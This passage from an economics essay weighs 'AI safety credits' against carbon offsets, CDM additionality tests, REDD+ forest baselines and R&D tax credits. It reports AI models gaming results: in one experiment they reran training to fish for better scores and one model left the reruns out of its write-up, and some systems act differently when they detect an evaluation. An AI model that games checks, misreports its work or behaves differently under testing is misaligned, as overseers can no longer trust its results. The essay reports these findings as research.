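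The study is a limited guide to what should earn credits. More capable models may come from richer companies that also spend more on making them behave well, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA also had a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. The team also left out fields without established benchmarks, such as transparency research, which tries to understand what happens inside a model. That work would earn no credits if they were awarded for benchmark gains.

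Research can be relabelled as safety work without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues describe how work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to count as safety research by default, how companies report capability-linked scores to look responsible, and how researchers frame proposals to suit funders. Safety credits would add a fourth reason for relabelling, because sellers would be paid for each unit approved.

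### Safety benchmarks since 2024

Some later benchmarks are less affected by general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, meaning whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from accuracy. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but no more honest under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general capability.

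So a programme could find tests that bigger models don't pass automatically, but it would then have to choose between tests that disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. It also found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren et al. had warned about part of BBQ two years earlier, but companies still often report it as their only bias benchmark when they release a model.

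*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which use tools such as email or a browser on a user's behalf. Of 18 models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On a test of whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The tests measure different behaviours, so neither result is wrong. But a lab could earn credits for improving this model under one test and not the other, so the choice of test would affect how much sellers earn.

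The second test also has a scoring rule that anyone could exploit. Its headline score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and does not directly reward recognising a safe record. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, ahead of five of the 21 real models. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records and would give this program 0.5, the same as guessing. However, balanced accuracy correlated much more strongly with general knowledge than a score based only on the safe records did, so this fix makes that problem worse.

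Models can undermine the tests as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some advanced systems recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, like a household that uses its new cookstove only when project staff visit.

### Counting papers that AI can write

Papers look like a sturdier unit, because independent reviewers decide whether to accept them. But reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

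This mattered less when a paper took months of work. AI agents can now produce one in days, and a lab can submit many and report only the acceptances. In 2025, workshop reviewers scored one of three papers by an AI system above the acceptance threshold. Three papers are far too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, the lab in the hypothetical example could get its 40 credits by submitting about 120 papers.

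Two experiments in 2026 tested how much such papers would be worth. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for AI model use, and time on graphics chips (GPUs). One question, on controlling the personas that language models adopt, came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, so it is close to what a safety credit might pay for. The agents did all the engineering and spent less than half of the $3,000. The original authors graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers objected, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

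The study was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They did find a few minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, so a lab could fill a registry with nearly worthless papers without cheating.

The other experiment did find misleading claims. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions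 of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand. An auditor who only confirmed that the papers existed and that the code ran could have missed the problem.

These results describe particular models from 2026, and newer ones may do much better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities behind AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. If agents become good researchers, the papers will be worth more, but a duty of 100 papers would become much cheaper to meet. A regulator that had set the number when each paper took a team several months would have to keep raising it.

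### Counting compute instead

Supporters of an input unit have a good answer to most of these objections. A programme that counts the computing power used in research doesn't need to judge papers or benchmarks. Data centres can log chip-hours automatically, and a seller can't inflate the count by giving generous survey answers. Meters also worked best for cookstoves. Companies are reluctant to give up compute, so a duty set in chip-hours would take something that matters to them. The pledges and proposals from OpenAI and the AI Futures Project use shares of compute, probably for similar reasons.

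A stove's meter records something fairly close to the result, because burning a known amount of pellets in place of wood does avoid emissions, though how much is disputed. A chip-hour, by contrast, could lead to an important discovery or to nothing. Epoch gave each of its two models 3,000 GPU-hours. One made a small gain and the other made none, but a compute meter would have recorded the same amount for both. If credits were based on compute, the reruns that only inflated the scores would also have earned them.

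The meter also doesn't record what the research was for. Epoch's task was to make models better at their work, which is capabilities research, but a lab could run similar experiments and classify them as safety research. Ren and colleagues report that "scalable oversight", originally the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, was increasingly used as a label for improving models' performance in mathematics. Tradable permits for large training runs would avoid this problem because a regulator that limits compute only needs to know the total.

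Counting compute would also change what research gets done. A theorist who uses little compute would earn almost nothing. A group that found a way to run its experiments on a tenth of the chips would lose nine-tenths of its credits, so it would have little reason to try. The hypothetical developer's 40 credits would tend to come from whichever outside labs ran the largest experiments.

A programme could meter chip-hours and have experts judge whether the work was relevant and competent. The AI Futures Project's proposal goes partway towards this by having companies publish their code and results. But judging research well takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues needed reviewers who had spent months on the same question, each reviewer took days, and they could cover only two papers.

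## Testing whether the work would have happened anyway

Once a crediting programme has chosen a unit, it has to work out which units the seller would have produced anyway. The CDM had a written test for this, and by the start of 2014 it had registered 7,418 projects. Researchers have since checked some of those decisions. Wind farms are the best projects to check, because developers in India and China also built hundreds of them without credits.

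### The steps of the CDM's test

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out four steps. The applicant works through them in the project document, an auditor checks the document, and the CDM's Executive Board makes the final decision.

1. Alternatives. The applicant lists what could realistically happen instead. The list has to include the same project without credits and, where it applies, leaving things as they are. Illegal options drop out, unless the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law. If the project is the only legal option left, it fails.
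2. Investment analysis. The applicant shows that the project would be a poor investment without credit money, either because an alternative pays better or because the return falls below a benchmark, the minimum that investors would accept. The result has to hold when the applicant varies the main assumptions within a realistic range.
3. Barriers. The applicant names an obstacle, such as a lack of trained engineers, that would stop the project without credits but would not stop at least one of the alternatives.
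4. Common practice. The applicant looks for similar projects in the same country. If there are some, the applicant has to explain how this one is essentially different.

Applicants can choose between steps 2 and 3, so a project that looks too profitable can still pass because of a barrier. There is also an optional check at the start, under which a project that is the first of its kind counts as additional and skips the other steps.

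The applicant supplies almost everything the auditor sees, including the list of alternatives, the building costs, the expected output and prices, the benchmark, the barrier, and the reasons why similar projects are different. An applicant can even search a single province for similar projects instead of the whole country, if it can justify that. The rules require applicants to use figures that are standard in the market and to show their working so that a reader can reproduce it. But applicants can take the benchmark from government bond rates plus a premium for risk, from commercial lending rates, from what investors expect of similar projects, or from an official figure. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that many project documents relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind their calculations.

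In 2005, the Executive Board decided that applicants had to show that a project was unattractive without credits, but not that credits would make it attractive. Cames and colleagues point out that a project could therefore pass the test even if the credits barely changed its finances.

### A wind farm with 6.7% extra income

A hypothetical 50-megawatt wind farm that averages 25% of its maximum output generates 50 × 8,760 hours × 0.25 = 109,500 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, which sell for $6.57 million at $60 each. If each MWh replaces power that would have caused 0.8 tonnes of emissions, the farm earns 87,600 credits. At $5 each, the credits bring in another $438,000, which is 6.7% of the electricity sales.

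An auditor has to judge whether that extra 6.7% in revenue decided the investment. The farm would earn the same extra money if electricity sold for $64 instead of $60, or if the wind were good enough for 26.7% output instead of 25%. Nobody knows either figure this precisely before the farm is built.

Suppose the farm costs $60 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and lasts 20 years. Its annual return is about 6.8% without credits and 7.8% with them. If the benchmark is 7.5%, the farm passes the investment analysis because it appears to need the credits to reach that return. But if the owner expects output of 27% of capacity and reports 25%, the true return without credits is about 8%, and the farm would have gone ahead anyway. Because of the 2005 decision, the owner could also pass with a benchmark of 9%, which the farm wouldn't reach even with credits.

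Cames and colleagues call this a signal-to-noise problem. If the uncertainty about a project's costs and income is larger than the credit money, it is unlikely that the credits settled the matter. They compared the returns that applicants had reported for different kinds of project:

| Project type | Average return without credits | Average return with credits |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing methane from coal mines | 2.1% | 29.5% |
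| Capturing gas from landfills | 2.5% | 18.0% |
| Hydropower | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| Wind power | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Solar power | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Credits turn coal mine and landfill projects from poor investments into very good ones, so an auditor could get many details wrong and still reach the same conclusion about whether a project needed them. For wind projects, credits add 2.6 percentage points to the return. The applicants supplied these figures and may have understated the returns without credits. The figures also assume credit prices of around €12, and prices later fell far below that.

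In some countries, the government could influence the result too. China's government set the price that wind farms received for their electricity. *Overcoming imperfections* (Morse and He, 2010) describes how the Executive Board questioned Chinese wind projects in 2009, out of concern that the government was setting prices to make projects count as additional. In the example above, setting the price at $60 instead of $64 would create a gap exactly as large as the credit income. The government could have ordinary reasons for choosing $60, so the price alone wouldn't prove manipulation.

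### Indian wind farms and their weaker neighbours

Calel and colleagues tested additionality without estimating anyone's returns. They compared wind farms built in the same Indian state and year, some with credits and some without, which sold electricity at the same regulated price and paid the same taxes. If a credited farm was at least as large as an uncredited one, in at least as windy a place and at least as close to the electricity grid, it was presumably at least as profitable. Since a developer built the uncredited farm, someone would very likely have built the credited one even without credits.

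In 2011, for example, a developer finished a 91.8 MW wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, India, that received carbon credits. Another farm opened without credits that year at Surajbari, ten miles away. It had a capacity of only 7.5 MW, its site would yield about 5% less power per MW, and its grid connection was three miles farther away than the Jangi farm's.

The data covered 1,346 wind farms, of which 476 were in the CDM. For 257 of the 476 (54%), the team found at least one weaker farm that had gone ahead without credits. Those 257 plainly viable farms received about 27 million credits, 52% of the total approved for Indian wind power. These figures are minimums, because a credited farm could still have been profitable even if the data included no weaker uncredited farm.

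The team also simulated a lottery that picked the same number of farms each year at random. In 996 of every 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to plainly viable farms than the CDM had. Calel and colleagues blame the selection process. Indian officials favoured the projects that contributed most to national development goals. These tended to be large farms in good locations, and the Executive Board had limited means to check and reject the projects that officials sent.

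The obvious objection is that credited farms had some hidden cost. The team tried several versions of this:

- If a neighbour only counts when it has at most half the capacity and half the wind, and is at least twice as far from the grid, more than 5 million credits still went to plainly viable farms.
- If credited sites were really 20% less windy and 20% further from the grid than the data suggest, the figure is about 17 million.
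- If the comparison covers only farms in the same village and year, the share of credited farms that were plainly viable falls from 54% to 13%. This is mostly because few villages had both kinds.

The finding that many farms didn't need credits is solid, but the figure of about half depends on farms in the same state and year being broadly alike. Around 200 approved applications had no matching wind farm, probably in many cases because nobody built one. Only 6.8% of these would have counted as plainly viable, which supports the assumption that farms were broadly alike. If the method had missed something important about profits, that share should have been higher.

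The other 219 credited farms could in principle make up for the bad credits, but each of their credits would have to represent 2.12 tonnes instead of one. Calel and colleagues also extend their result to the whole CDM and estimate 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. That estimate is much less certain because, as the table above shows, Indian wind farms have little in common with projects such as coal mines that capture methane.

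### Chinese wind farms with the same returns

The figure of zero for Chinese wind power comes from a chapter that Joern Huenteler co-wrote in Chan's *Essays on Energy Technology Innovation Policy* (2015). It covered 2,051 wind projects, including the 1,494 credited ones. Huenteler and Chan matched credited and uncredited projects on every characteristic they could observe, as they describe in *The Additionality of Carbon Offsets in the Chinese Wind Sector* (2016). More than half of the credited projects had a close match.

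They then used wind data to model each farm's return, the same figure that CDM applicants had to report. The average and spread of returns were very similar for farms with and without credits in every year they studied. If credits had gone to farms that needed them, the credited farms should have had lower returns before counting credit revenue.

This evidence is a bit weaker than it seems. Some developers may have built farms expecting credits they never got, so an uncredited farm doesn't prove that credits were unnecessary. State-owned companies with cheap loans may also have built farms that others couldn't afford. It is also hard to tell which developers went without credits. Calel and colleagues considered studying China too, but could not identify a single wind project there without CDM support.

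Huenteler and Chan could not estimate how much CDM money had helped the Chinese wind industry as a whole, but they consider a large effect plausible. According to Probst and colleagues, the credited farms used larger turbines and more foreign technology, though this is a benefit of the CDM only if the farms needed the credits. An effect on the whole industry might have been good for the climate, but nobody could have issued credits for it to particular farms. Verra and the Gold Standard have since stopped accepting wind projects in most countries.

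### Why the wrong sellers come first

Even a careful auditor can only assess the projects that apply, and credits attract the projects that need them least, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose 100 sellers can each offer one credit. Eighty would do the work anyway, so any payment is a bonus for them. The other 20 each need $30 to do it.

| Price and test | Sellers who would do it anyway | Sellers who need the money | Share additional |
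|---|---|---|---|
| $10, no test | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| $30, no test | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| $10, test that catches three in four | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| $30, test that catches three in four | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Suppose 80 of 100 possible credits are for work that would have happened anyway, and the other 20 are for work that happens if credits sell for $30 but not if they sell for $10. At $10, only the 80 are sold, so buyers get no new work. At $30, all 100 are sold, and a buyer who takes them all pays $3,000 for 20 units of new work, or $150 each. A test that rejects three-quarters of the 80 raises the share of credits that fund new work from a fifth to a half at $30. At $10 the test can't raise that share, because none of the credits on sale fund new work.

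The hypothetical AI developer needs 40 credits. If 80 sellers will accept $10, they will undercut the other 20, and all 40 credits will come from work that was happening anyway, making the total 60 units instead of 100. If the developer pays $30 and picks sellers at random, it can expect 8 additional credits, for a total of 68. But like a buyer of carbon credits, it has no reason to pay more.

Strict paperwork can make the mix of credits worse. If applying costs $5 a credit, the 80 whose work would have happened anyway still make $5 each at a price of $10. The other 20 now need $35 instead of $30, so at a price of $30 they drop out, and their share falls from 20% to zero. The paperwork only helps if it screens out enough of the 80 to make up for this.

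Wind developers had another reason to sort themselves this way. The CDM awarded credits in proportion to the power a farm produced, so developers with the best sites earned the most. American landowners gained for a similar reason when they enrolled forests they had not planned to log heavily.

### Tax credits for research

The closest thing to AI safety credits that economists have studied is the research and development (R&D) tax credit, which lowers a company's taxes if it does research. Studies generally find that these tax credits lead to some new research but also pay companies for research they would have done anyway.

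To avoid paying for as much research that would have happened anyway, governments can limit a tax credit to spending above a base, such as the previous year's figure. Suppose a company spent $100 million on research last year and would spend $110 million this year without a credit, or $114 million with one. A 25% credit on all of this year's spending costs the government $28.5 million and leads to $4 million of new research. A 25% credit on only the spending above the base costs $3.5 million and leads to the same amount of new research. Even then, the company would have spent $10 million of the $14 million above the base without the credit.

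The base, like any baseline, can also be too high. If the company's sales collapse and it plans to spend only $80 million, the credit is out of reach, even though this may be when it would make the most difference. Using last year's spending as the base creates another problem. An extra $1 million this year earns the company $250,000, but it also raises next year's base by $1 million. If the company is above the base again next year, that cuts its credit by $250,000, so it only gains by getting the money a year early.

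Companies can also relabel other costs as research. In China, companies got a large tax cut once their research spending passed a threshold, and some reached it partly by counting administrative expenses as research. A base doesn't prevent this and may even encourage it, since relabelling is the cheapest way to show an increase.

A programme's rules sometimes help researchers measure its effect. If only companies with fewer than 500 employees get a higher rate, for example, economists can compare companies just below the limit with similar ones just above it. Calel and colleagues looked for opportunities like this in carbon offsetting and know of no successful examples. An AI safety credit programme could create such an opportunity by choosing among qualified applicants by lottery and then checking how much research the losers did without the money.

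A tax credit that pays for existing research wastes money, but an offset that does so also lets the buyer do less itself. Calel and colleagues draw this contrast between offsets and subsidies in general. If only 4 in 14 of the AI developer's 40 credits represented new work, its total would be about 71 units instead of 100.

### The proposed AI security tax credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes a 25% tax credit for AI companies that uses this kind of base, the previous year's spending. The credit would cover eight areas, including alignment, security, data privacy, and research on how people and AI work together. Companies would have to publish their findings and keep a public policy on how they manage risks as their models improve. The credit would end after ten years so that lawmakers could review whether it worked.

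The rule about the previous year is meant to stop the credit from paying for existing work, but the group's own example doesn't quite fit that aim. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a fictional company that spends $40 million on qualifying research and gets a 25% credit on the whole amount, or $10 million. If the company had spent $39 million the year before, it would receive $10 million for a $1 million increase that it may have planned anyway. If the credit covered only the increase, the company would receive $250,000.

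Haykel also describes the $10 million as tax-free income. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, this would save the company $2.1 million, or about 5% of its research spending. That is less than the 6.7% that credits added to the wind farm's income, and would probably change few decisions. So depending on how lawmakers read the proposal, the reward could be far too generous or too small to matter. The proposal is an early outline, and a bill would have to settle this.

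Last year's spending is also an easy baseline to beat in an industry that grows this fast. If a company always spends 2% of its budget on safety research and its budget doubles, its safety spending also doubles, so it qualifies for credits without having changed its priorities. Measuring safety research as a share of total spending would avoid this, although a company could still meet that baseline by relabelling other work as safety research.

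Haykel suggests that the credit could be tradeable, so that loss-making companies, which have no tax to save, could sell it to profitable ones. This would look a bit like a market in safety credits, but the buyer would get a lower tax bill and could not claim to have done the research.

### How a research lab would do on the CDM's test

If a programme applied the CDM's test to the outside lab that sells credits to the hypothetical developer, nearly every project would qualify for the optional "first of its kind" shortcut, because research that isn't new in some way is hardly worth doing. The programme would have to define "first of its kind" by topic or method, and sellers would argue about where one topic ends and the next begins.

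The investment analysis would also be too easy to pass. A CDM project with no income besides credits only has to show that some alternative costs less. This makes sense for a landfill that burns off its gas, because the owner would probably do nothing without payment. Doing nothing is always cheaper for a research lab too, but universities and charities regularly do unprofitable research because they think it matters, and they pay for it with grants.

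The CDM's rules let applicants count subsidies as income, and a safety programme could require labs to count their grants. This would catch a lab that already had the money for a project, but not one that would have received a grant six months later, or one that waits to apply for grants until it knows whether its credits will sell.

A lab could also claim that lack of funding was its barrier and show a rejection letter as evidence. But researchers often apply several times before they succeed, so most projects that eventually go ahead would have such a letter. Auditors would do better to check common practice. If thirty university groups study how to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, and only two of them sell credits, those two would need to explain why they couldn't have done the work without the money.

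The method that worked for Indian wind farms would be harder to apply to research groups. Size, wind and distance to the grid account for much of the difference in profits between wind farms in the same state and year. Research groups differ in their funders, interests and reputation, and a large group at a famous university might drop a topic that a small one pursues out of conviction. So a weaker lab doing the work without credits would be weaker evidence about whether a stronger one would have done it anyway.

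### Which safety research pays for itself

Some safety research earns money. A company that sells a chatbot doesn't want it to insult customers, leak their details, or give them false legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show how far this motive could go. In this model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each accident costs the firm using the language model, and both the firm and the provider can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

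In the model, a firm keeps adding training data until the next batch costs more than the accidents it would prevent. Leaving out what the provider contributes, the amount is

*k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

Here *b* is the cost of accidents to the firm, *A* is how strongly its profits react to its costs, *λ* is the price of a unit of safety data, and *β* is how quickly accidents fall as the data grows. In an invented example where *β* is 1 and *bA*/*λ* is 400, the firm buys √400 = 20 units without any credit or rule. Ten such firms would have 200 units, five times as many as the hypothetical developer needs, and could sell them for little more than the cost of the paperwork.

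Under the formula, the firm buys less safety work when others bear part of the harm. If it pays for only a quarter of the damage, *b* falls to a quarter of its earlier value and the firm buys 10 units. If it pays for 1%, it buys 2. Most of the safety work worth doing then goes undone, so payment for that work is much more likely to be additional.

A subsidy for work that is already profitable produces little additional work. If the government covered 25% of the cost of safety data, *λ* would fall by a quarter, and the firm would buy about 23 units instead of 20. It would collect the subsidy on all 23, but only about 3 would be new.

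Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, because its work helps every firm and it cannot charge them for the full benefit. This suggests that outside money is most needed for work that benefits everyone who uses a model, rather than work that improves one company's product.

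Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only everyday errors that become rarer with more data. It assumes that the firms are all alike and that AI does not let one of them drive the others out of business. The argument is purely mathematical, so it can show that a profit motive for safety is plausible but not how large it is in any real company.

One case suggests that companies have less motive to fund safety research on long-term risks. In 2023, OpenAI pledged computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, both its leaders had resigned and the company had disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is one company and one side of the story, but it is roughly what we would expect if companies readily fund research that improves this year's product and are reluctant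 to fund research on systems that don't exist yet.

If credits for both kinds of research sold at the same price, the commercially useful kind would come to market first. A company that has already taught its chatbot not to give legal advice can write up the work and sell it for $10. A group that studies whether a model is hiding its goals from its developers may have no customers, and might need the full $30. The tax credit that ARI proposes has the same weakness. It would pay the same 25% for alignment research as for research on data privacy or on how people work with AI, which companies have commercial reasons to do.

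A programme could apply the lesson from coal mines and landfills and accept only research with no other source of income. That would exclude a lot of useful work, but most of it would continue without credits. However, research that has no other income now may attract paying customers later. When chatbots only answered questions, few customers cared whether a model would secretly disobey them. As companies give AI agents access to their email and accounts, customers have more reason to pay for proof that the agents won't secretly disobey them. The programme would have to keep removing research from its list of eligible topics, against the wishes of everyone who had been selling credits for it.

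## Setting the baseline from which credits are counted

A project that passes an additionality test still needs a baseline, which determines how many credits it gets. Baseline errors are easiest to see in avoided-deforestation projects (REDD+), because several groups of researchers have recalculated their baselines.

### How a forest project got its baseline

Verra requires a REDD+ forest to be fully forested when the project starts, so the forest's own past is a poor guide to what threatens it. The project owner had to borrow a history from somewhere else. Under Verra's first-generation rules, the work went roughly like this:

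1. The owner picked a reference area with similar forest, slopes, roads and local pressures. Two of the four main methodologies allowed differences of about 10% from the project, one allowed 20%, and one set no limit.
2. The owner used satellite images to measure how much forest the reference area had lost, typically over the past ten years.
3. The owner extended that loss into the future, as a simple average or with a statistical trend.
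4. The owner transferred the predicted loss to the project, either in proportion to its size or with a risk map that ranked which patches would go first.

An auditor then checked the result, and the baseline usually stayed fixed for ten years.

In a hypothetical example, a reference area of 100,000 hectares has lost 1,000 hectares a year, or 1%. At that rate, a project forest of 20,000 hectares would lose 200 hectares a year, or 1,000 over five years. The forest loses only 250 hectares in that time, so the programme credits the owner with saving 750.

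Now suppose researchers find closely similar forests elsewhere in the country that have no project, and an equal area of them lost 300 hectares. The project therefore saved 50 hectares, not 750. If each hectare holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the owner received 375,000 credits for a reduction of 25,000 tonnes, an offset achievement ratio of about 7%.

The owner may have correctly measured both the 1% annual loss in the reference area and the loss of only 250 hectares in the project forest. The mistake was to assume that, without the project, the project forest would have shrunk at the same rate as the reference area.

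The rules also left owners plenty of choice. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, rebuilt the baselines of four real projects under all four methodologies, with seven versions for each project:

| Project | Lowest baseline (hectares lost) | Highest baseline | Baseline the project used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, to 2018 | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
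| Peru, to 2017 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo, to 2020 | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| Colombia, to 2020 | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |

On average, the highest baseline was more than 14 times the lowest. Most of the spread in Brazil came from the software that drew the risk map, and the rules allowed either of the two programs the team tried. Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the one the project had used. Some of that gap comes from different forest maps rather than from the owners' choices, so it doesn't prove that anyone deliberately picked the most generous option, though an owner who wanted to could have.

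### Checking a baseline against forests without projects

Researchers have mostly used two methods to estimate what would have happened to a forest without its project.

A synthetic control is a weighted average of several areas without projects, with the weights chosen so that its past matches the project's. Suppose a project forest lost 10, 12 and 14 hectares in the three years before the project began. Area A lost 6, 8 and 10, and area B lost 14, 16 and 18. Neither area is a good match, but their average matches exactly. If A loses 12 hectares in the next year and B loses 20, we would expect the project forest to have lost 16 without the project. If it lost 13, the project saved 3.

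Matching compares much smaller areas of land. For each plot inside the project, researchers look for one outside it with the same kind of forest, a similar slope and a similar distance to the nearest town. They then compare how many plots in each group lost their trees.

Thales West, a scientist who used to audit carbon projects, led two of the best-known studies that use synthetic controls. In 2020, his team examined 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon and found a benefit in four, by Verra's count. Government policy had cut Brazil's deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, but the projects' baselines were still based on the earlier, higher rates. The owners could therefore earn credits for reductions that the government had achieved.

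No such national fall could explain the results of the second study. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 27 projects in six other countries. For each project, West's team built a control from circles of land elsewhere in the country and checked whether its forest loss had tracked the project's before the start date, which left 26 sites with a usable control. In the preprint, only six of these had lost significantly less forest than their controls. Projects did best in Peru, where they saved an average of 686 hectares a year against baseline losses of 3,661. The owners of the 18 projects with enough public data had predicted 89 million credits by 2020, and West's team judged 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, to be sound.

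*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the main study to use matching, reported better results. It compared plots of 30 by 30 metres in and around 40 projects. Forest loss was lower than in the matched plots at 34 projects and slightly higher at six. Overall, the projects cut forest loss by 47% in their first five years.

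These results are more consistent than they seem. If the invented project had cut forest loss by 47%, the control forests would have lost about 472 hectares while the project lost 250. The project would have succeeded in saving about 222 hectares, but it would still have received more than three times as many credits as it should have.

*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. Some projects cover several separate areas, making 66 areas in total, and 21 of these lost significantly less forest than their controls. Some of the other 45 may also have saved forest, but too little to detect.

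### Why two teams disagree about the same projects

The estimates of forest loss behind West's 10.5% and Guizar-Coutiño's 18.5% for the same 26 projects may be quite close, even though the gap between the two percentages looks large.

In the invented case, with 750 hectares credited, a ratio of 10.5% means that the control forests lost about 329 hectares, and a ratio of 18.5% means that they lost about 389. The two teams would agree that the project itself lost 250 hectares, and their estimates for the controls would differ by only 18%, but one team's ratio would be three-quarters higher than the other's. Small disagreements about the controls have a large effect because the saving is calculated by subtracting the project's loss from the controls' loss.

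Several differences in method could produce a gap this large. West's team compared whole projects with a handful of large circles, while Guizar-Coutiño's compared many small plots. The teams also used different forest maps. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues counted damage to intact forest as a loss even if the trees later grew back. They looked only at the first five years, while West's two studies covered 6 and 7.6 years on average. In Peru, West's team found a benefit only in the first four years, so a shorter study would make the same projects look better.

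Verra has emphasized these disagreements. It reports that the teams reached the same conclusion on five of the 12 Brazilian projects it lists and three of the ten elsewhere. But West's 2023 study counted only statistically significant savings, while the count of 34 successes for Guizar-Coutiño includes any decrease in deforestation. A later paper by Guizar-Coutiño's own group described the same result as 33 of 40 projects having avoided little or no deforestation.

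### The January 2023 investigation

In January 2023, while West's second study was still a preprint, the Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the non-profit journalism group SourceMaterial published a joint investigation of Verra's forest credits. According to Carbon Brief's *Cropped 25 January 2023* (2023), the Guardian reported that more than 90% of them were "worthless".

SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* (2023) reports the findings of the nine-month investigation. Using the data behind West's two studies, the journalists calculated that 5.5 million of 95 million credits represented real emissions reductions, and that only eight of 29 projects had reduced emissions. They also found from Guizar-Coutiño's data on 32 projects that these had exaggerated the amount of forest they saved by 406% on average, and that only six had not exaggerated it.

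The reporters also looked at how some baselines were set. A project at Lake Kariba in Zimbabwe first estimated that it would prevent 52 million tonnes of emissions, and later raised this to 197 million. South Pole, the Swiss company running it, said that its original calculation was more cautious than Verra's methodology required, and that Verra had objected and ordered it to start again. Verra declined to comment on this. In 2008, an auditor reviewing one of the four main methodologies warned that it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and suggested a change. Verra's final version let project owners choose between the auditor's change and the original.

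Verra's chief executive at the time, David Antonioli, conceded that any such baseline involves "a leap of faith". But Verra rejected the investigation's conclusions and published a long technical review. Besides arguing that the control areas missed local threats to the forests, it raised two main objections:

- The satellite data were too coarse or not suitable for measuring deforestation.
- The journalists had not published their calculations, and for the 32 projects they had used the owners' early predictions instead of the credits that Verra actually issued.

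Verra's last objection is fair but limited. Outsiders could not check the journalists' arithmetic, and projects often receive fewer credits than they first predict. Judging Verra's other objections requires evidence from forests, and later studies have provided some.

### What later studies support

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023), a rebuttal of West's published paper, gives the most detailed case for Verra's side. The group that wrote it includes staff of a satellite-mapping company, an employee of Conservation International, which runs forest projects, and a member of a Verra advisory group. Their interests are relevant, but many of their points are specific enough to check.

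One of these is about a project in Congolese rainforest. Three of the four areas in its synthetic control were mostly savanna woodland, and the fourth was rainforest more than 600 kilometres away. A logging concession covered the whole project area but none of the control areas. This is a bad comparison, but the project owner's reference area was also about 650 kilometres away, and had more people and better access to markets than the project.

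Mitchard and colleagues also found that 24 of the 30 sites they re-examined failed at least one of two stricter tests of whether the controls had matched the projects before they began. When they removed one step from West's method for choosing controls, the result reversed at seven sites. For one Colombian project, the estimate changed from 7,000 hectares saved to 2,500 hectares lost. West's estimate for any single project is therefore unreliable.

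Their argument about satellite data has a simple formula behind it. A map misses some cleared forest and wrongly marks some standing forest as cleared. If it makes these mistakes at the same rate everywhere, then

measured saving = true saving × (*D* − *F*)

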